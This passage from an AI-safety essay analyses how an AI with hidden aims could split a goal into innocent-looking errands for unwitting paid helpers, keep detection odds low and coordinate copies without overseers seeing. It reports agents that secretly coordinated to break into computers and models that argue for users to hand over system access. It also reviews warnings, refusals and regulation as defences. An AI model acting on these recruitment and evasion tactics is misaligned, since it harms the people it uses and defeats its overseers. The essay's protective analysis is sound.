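But an alarm may not stop the plan. Helpers can report only what they know, and the police would see little significance in a complaint that someone had paid €9 for a video of a person walking in circles. If investigators needed two alarms before they saw a pattern, the risk of detection with two helpers per task would fall from 33% to 6%. With three helpers per task, it would be 12%. A provider or marketplace that could see all the requests could connect them much more easily than any of the helpers could.

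The system could divide the tasks more finely so that each one revealed less, but more tasks would then have to succeed. Cutting every task in half would turn 20 tasks into 40. With two helpers per task, each still 90% reliable, the chance of completion would fall from 82% to 67%. The total risk of an alarm would stay at 33% if each helper became half as likely to raise one. Finer division therefore makes sense only if it greatly lowers suspicion or makes each task much easier to get right.

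### Goals that do not divide

Some goals require a step that nobody can make look harmless. If a plan depends on a secret known to one person or a decision by one official, someone must still win over that person. Whether this most important step can succeed then depends on the weakest-link argument, and dividing the rest of the plan among helpers only makes the other steps easier.

Other goals need judgement from someone who understands them. A person repairing a machine decides what to try next based on what they have just seen, which they can do only if they know what the machine is supposed to do. Twenty strangers with one instruction each would have to report anything unexpected back to the system. Oak Ridge could use thousands of operators who didn't know the purpose of their work because their job hardly changed from day to day, but the people who invented the process had to know what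 it was for.

Someone also has to put the results together. An AI can do this itself when the results are information, such as the answers to telephone calls, but a person must usually receive and combine physical objects, and that person sees more of the plan than anyone else. They could still be unwitting, as the women in Kuala Lumpur said they were, but then they may not realise it if they make a mistake.

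An AI that can't see the work must ask for evidence. Such requests are already common on RentAHuman, where 37% of the listings in YeckehZaare's study asked for a photograph and 31% for proof of the worker's identity. Of the listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot, 75% asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those labelled human. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis. But if agents do need more proof, helpers may find their requests stranger, and investigators will have photographs and messages to find.

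### Money and memory

Money seems to be a small obstacle. The median job in Mehta and Deshkumar's data offered $25, so 20 tasks with two helpers each would cost about $1,000. The $50,000 that Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal would pay for 2,000 helpers at that price. But an agent generally spends from someone else's account, and the owner can see the charges. The prices are also only what requesters offered, mostly for jobs they never filled, and careful work might cost much more.

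The system also has to keep track of which tasks are finished, which helpers failed and what should happen next. One agent with lasting notes could do this from a single account. It wouldn't need a billion users to provide free helpers, because it could hire strangers through a marketplace on a modest budget.

A public chatbot would have a harder time recruiting its own users. It holds millions of separate conversations, and even when it has access to a user's earlier ones, it has no record of what other users have done. Suppose it asked each user to do one of the 20 tasks, chosen at random because it had no list of which were finished. Covering all 20 would take about 72 helpers on average if every helper succeeded, and 80 if each succeeded 90% of the time. The last few tasks would take longest, since most new helpers would repeat something already done. Eighty helpers would have a 55% risk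 of raising at least one alarm.

The chatbot would also have no signal for when to stop recruiting. If it made such a request in one in 10,000 of 100 million daily conversations, and every user asked agreed, it would recruit 10,000 helpers a day. At the same 1% rate, about 100 of them would raise an alarm.

Shared notes or messages between conversations would solve both problems. AI systems can sometimes create such channels themselves. According to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated to break into outside computers in 2026, and nobody discovered it for more than two months.

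Copies of one model might also coordinate without communicating, because they would tend to reason alike. Each could work out the same plan and follow the same rule for choosing a task, much as two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station. This would spread the tasks more evenly, but the copies still wouldn't know which helpers had failed. If they disagreed about the plan, the parts wouldn't fit together.

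### Whether an oracle could do it

An oracle AI would be badly suited to splitting a goal among unwitting helpers. It couldn't pay anyone, start a conversation or check whether someone had done what it suggested. It would have to wait until a user asked a question that it could believably answer by suggesting the task. For example, it might recommend that a user who wanted to learn photography practise on a particular building. If the developer reset it after each run, it would learn about earlier tasks only if a later user mentioned them.

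Armstrong's precautions would make it even harder for an AI to split a goal among unwitting helpers. Ten operators who work together can compare answers, and narrow questions give the AI few chances to suggest errands. A public chatbot that only answers questions isn't subject to these precautions and could ask far more people to run errands, but it still can't hire them, pay them or follow up.

The system would also need to pursue one goal across many separate conversations. If it aims only to give a good answer in the current conversation, it has no reason to give a user a task that would help only in someone else's conversation. GPT-4o's flattery differs in this respect because it did not require a goal that lasted beyond each conversation.

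A single user could supply most of what an oracle lacks, and in effect turn it into an agent, by keeping its notes, paying its helpers and bringing back the results. The helpers could all be unwitting, but this user would have to know a good deal about the plan or trust the system enough not to ask. The weakest-link argument was supposed to solve the problem of finding such a person.

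## What can replace the screening of operators

A provider can't screen a billion users, but screening operators was only part of the plan for an oracle AI. The developer would also have trained the operators, limited what the oracle could write and had independent experts check its answers. The provider of a public service can take some similar measures. Besides monitoring conversations, it can shorten its model's replies, warn users, train the model to refuse some requests and look out for users at particular risk.

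The weakest-link argument sets a very high standard for these measures. Suppose that 1,000 of a billion users would do what a system asks, and that a measure protects each of them independently with the same probability:

| Chance that the measure protects each person | Expected number still persuadable | Chance that at least one is still persuadable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 500 | almost 100% |
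| 99% | 10 | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% |

A warning that saved half of all scam victims would be a great success, but the same success rate here would still leave 500 persuadable users. The warning would matter more if such users were rarer. If a billion users included one persuadable person on average, halving that average would cut the chance of there being at least one from 63% to 39%.

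### Shorter and slower replies

Armstrong suggested limiting an oracle's answers, even to yes or no. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a much milder limit in their experiments with elite debaters. They made one version of the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, so its replies averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds. This cut its effect on opinions by 4.2 percentage points. It was then no more persuasive than the debaters who had practised against the AI, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

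The slower AI kept about 70% of its effect. It mostly lost information. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell by about two thirds, to 12, and participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their sense of being understood fell by only 7 points, and they rated the AI 7.5 points more human.

A limit on information may do little to help the most strongly affected users. The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied were full of flattery and romance, which don't take many words. The limit also matters less as conversations get longer. At 55 words a reply, the slower AI would need about 35 replies, or roughly an hour, to write as much as the faster one wrote in a typical conversation. The 19 people's logs averaged about 20,000 messages each.

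If susceptibility follows a normal curve, even this modest loss of persuasive power might protect many of the most persuadable people. But the experiment measured only average changes in opinion, and facts were the least effective of eight strategies for getting petition signatures. Leaving an AI room for fewer facts may therefore do little to reduce its ability to get people to act.

Providers also have little reason to impose such a limit, because a chatbot that took a minute and a half to write three sentences would be nearly useless for drafting a report.

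### Warnings that reduced persuasion

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this disclosure makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies. Some participants saw no notice, some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and others saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

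Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice, by 13.1 among those who saw only the label and by 6.3 among those who also saw the instructions. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They did not leave early, so shorter conversations can't explain their smaller increase in support.

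A warning can also work without revealing a chatbot's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a model, some participants read a short message explaining that language models may have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The model then argued about housing policy or another political topic, usually against the participant's view.

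The warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% on average, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would take made no detectable difference. Trust in AI as a whole did not fall significantly, so people had not simply become more suspicious of every chatbot.

A notice can tell people something new without making a message less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it, compared with 94.6% of those who saw a label attributing it to an expert AI. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference to that shift.

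Knowing who wrote an argument doesn't reveal what is wrong with it, but readers have a reason to look for what is missing if they know the writer set out to persuade. Images are different, because a photograph's value as evidence depends on whether a camera took it. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

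### Warnings that did not help

Some warnings have failed even though they described the problem accurately. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. The strongest label, which stayed on screen throughout, warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and that this harms relationships and well-being. People who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they felt about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

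The trial can't rule out a small benefit from the labels, since the confidence interval for how right people felt includes a reduction of up to 0.20 standard deviations. It also had no group that talked to an unflattering chatbot, so it doesn't show how much influence the labels could have removed. The researchers suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the labels did not change.

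Warnings also failed to reduce the influence of biased writing assistants. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports two experiments on 2,582 people by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Participants wrote a short essay while an AI suggested phrases that favoured one side. In the first experiment, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to that side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. In the second, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

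One explanation is that people infer what they believe from what they have just written. Even if a warning makes them distrust the assistant, it doesn't make them distrust their own essay. This may not be the whole explanation, because opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggestions.

In a shopping experiment, warning people and labelling sponsored products helped at most a little. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4% of people using an ordinary search page and 61.2% of those using a chatbot told to promote those books. When the researchers warned chatbot users and labelled each sponsored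 book, 55.5% still chose one. This difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1 point. Perhaps people saw little reason to resist, since they had no firm view to defend and a promoted book might be good.

The two warnings about political persuasion worked when a chatbot argued for a position and people could argue back, but the warnings did much less when the chatbot flattered people, recommended products or helped them write. The trials differ in other ways too, so this pattern is tentative. If it holds, it counts against critics of the weakest-link argument, because the users who gave up homes and relationships had mostly been talking to chatbots that agreed with them.

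All these trials measured average effects. A warning that halves the average effect may halve everyone's change of opinion, or it may protect half of the people completely and the others not at all. If it works by prompting people to argue back, it will presumably help people who never argue back the least.

Warnings could help more if they also led people to report manipulation. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the people a system approached would comply and one in 1,000 would report it. The system would then have a 50% chance of getting someone to comply before anyone reported it. If a warning halved compliance and doubled reporting, that chance would fall to 20%. None of these trials measured whether people would report a chatbot. In the shopping experiment, only 14.6% of people noticed any bias when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its persuasion, although hiding it also cut the share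 who chose a sponsored book to 40.7%.

A provider can disclose only what it knows. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could show participants the chatbot's instructions because they had written them. If a system had an aim its developer did not know about, the developer would have no such instructions to publish. A general warning avoids this problem, but it would have to appear above every conversation, and people would probably soon stop reading it.

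### Models that refuse

A model that refuses to argue for something harmful protects every user, including those whom a warning would not help. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested how often models refuse. The researchers instructed models to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions about cake to calls for kidnapping, and another model judged whether each reply attempted to persuade. No human had to hear the arguments, so the researchers could test requests that would be unethical in an experiment on people.

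Models that almost always refused to help with a crime were often willing to try to persuade someone else to commit one. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, attempted this on about 30% of the most harmful topics. A copy of GPT-4o retrained on harmful examples almost never refused.

Six months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that the results had diverged. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the most harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on nearly all of them, compared with 35% for its predecessor. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% when the researchers made the instructions less insistent, and to about 25% when they let it reason for longer. Developers have since replaced all three models, but the results show that training can nearly eliminate this behaviour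 and that it can return in a new model.

The tests also covered statements that undermine human control, such as that the user should give the AI full access to a computer system. These statements come closest to what an AI with its own aims might want from a helper. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for such statements or for conspiracy theories.

Anyone refused by one model can also try another. *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, a small replication by Begmuratov, found that four open models argued for conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases.

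Persuasion experiments often do not account for refusals. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) adapts methods from seven academic studies, five of which do not mention them. It counts each refusal as an attempt with no effect, which makes sense for describing a model as its developer released it. But if a model refused half the time and otherwise moved opinion by 12 points, its average effect would be 6 points, even though it could move opinion by 12 whenever it tried. The 12-point figure matters more for an AI pursuing its own aim, because it would not refuse to act on that aim.

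Tests like FAR.AI's give the models their goals, so they are most informative about people misusing a model. Training a model to refuse might also make it less inclined to manipulate anyone on its own initiative, but these tests could not show that.

### Minors and users in crisis

Providers can't vet users in advance, but they can give extra protection to those who seem at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. The company had also introduced parental controls that can alert a parent when a teenager seems in acute distress. The parent, who can step in from outside the conversation, then partly fills the role of a second operator.

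Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, require similar protections. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they are talking to an AI. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, legislators are also considering warning labels, and another New York bill would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors.

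These laws are unusual in addressing the few people at greatest risk, regardless of how the average user is affected. The crisis procedures are probably more useful than the reminders that a chatbot is an AI. In the trials by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and by Ibrahim and colleagues, telling people this had no detectable effect on the chatbot's influence. Neither trial studied people in a crisis, but Jonathan Gavalas died even though, according to Google, Gemini had told him it was an AI.

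Safeguards for users at risk would also miss some people who might help an AI. A lonely adult with a grievance and no sign of suicidal thoughts, for example, would not set off a crisis procedure. Identifying vulnerable users carries a risk of its own. Williams and colleagues found that training could teach a model to exploit people whom its notes described as gullible, so a provider that detects vulnerability should be careful about what it tells the model.

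### Company thresholds and European rules

AI companies set their own thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that it covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. The company measures both how often a model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds, but still described the threshold as exploratory in March 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026).

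The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April, adds lower warning levels for some other dangers, including biological weapons and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, but not for manipulation. It treats manipulation as misuse by people and ties the threshold to large-scale harm. A single user could cause such harm, so the definition doesn't exclude the weakest-link case. But the company's tests compare groups of volunteers, and even average effects on a group can be hard to measure. Kowal and colleagues note that in Google's tests, the odds of changing participants' beliefs roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but the samples were too small to show whether the increase was real.

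When deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, Google DeepMind may also consider what other public models can do. This makes sense for misuse, because someone refused by one model could turn to another. It makes less sense for a model with its own aims, because the existence of other dangerous models doesn't reduce the danger it poses.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's own risk thresholds, and said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and guidelines for model behaviour. The earlier framework's highest level of persuasion risk described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. A model that could do this to one person in a million would have fallen far below that level, even though it would be enough for the weakest-link argument.

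The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does list harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. This category covers attempts to influence large populations or decision-makers in high-stakes positions. Including decision-makers brings the code closer to the weakest-link argument than either company's threshold, since a few well-placed people may matter more than a large shift in public opinion. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The AI Act itself bans systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and harm to one person can be enough.

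### Requests that look harmless

Warnings and refusals are much less effective against distributed recruitment, because they depend on a person or model detecting that something is wrong. A model asked to write a listing for a job photographing a shop front has no reason to refuse, and a person who takes the job is not being swayed by an argument.

If a general warning halved people's willingness to run such errands for an AI, the system with 20 jobs to fill would have to ask about 400 people instead of 200, which would hardly slow it down. Labelling the requester as an AI might not even have that effect, since the sign-holder in Budapest was evidently happy to work for one.

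A warning could still help if it made helpers more likely to raise an alarm. In the earlier plan with 20 tasks and two helpers for each, if each helper's chance of raising an alarm rose from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one alarm would rise from 33% to 55%, and the chance of completing every task without an alarm would fall from 55% to 36%. But a helper needs something to report, and someone warned that AI systems can manipulate people wouldn't know from the warning why they were asked to photograph a shop front.

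Disclosing the purpose of each task would address Zittrain's complaint that crowd workers can't judge what they are contributing to. Marketplaces could require this, but an AI system with a concealed goal would state false purposes, and it could easily invent 20 believable ones.

Restrictions on the system itself are more promising. A provider can cap an agent's spending, require permission before it contacts anyone new, and keep records that link each errand to the agent that requested it. A marketplace can check for itself whether software submitted a listing, instead of relying on the requester's label. These measures would do less against a chatbot that asked its own users for small favours, since it would spend nothing and contact nobody new. The provider would then have to look for related requests across different people's conversations.
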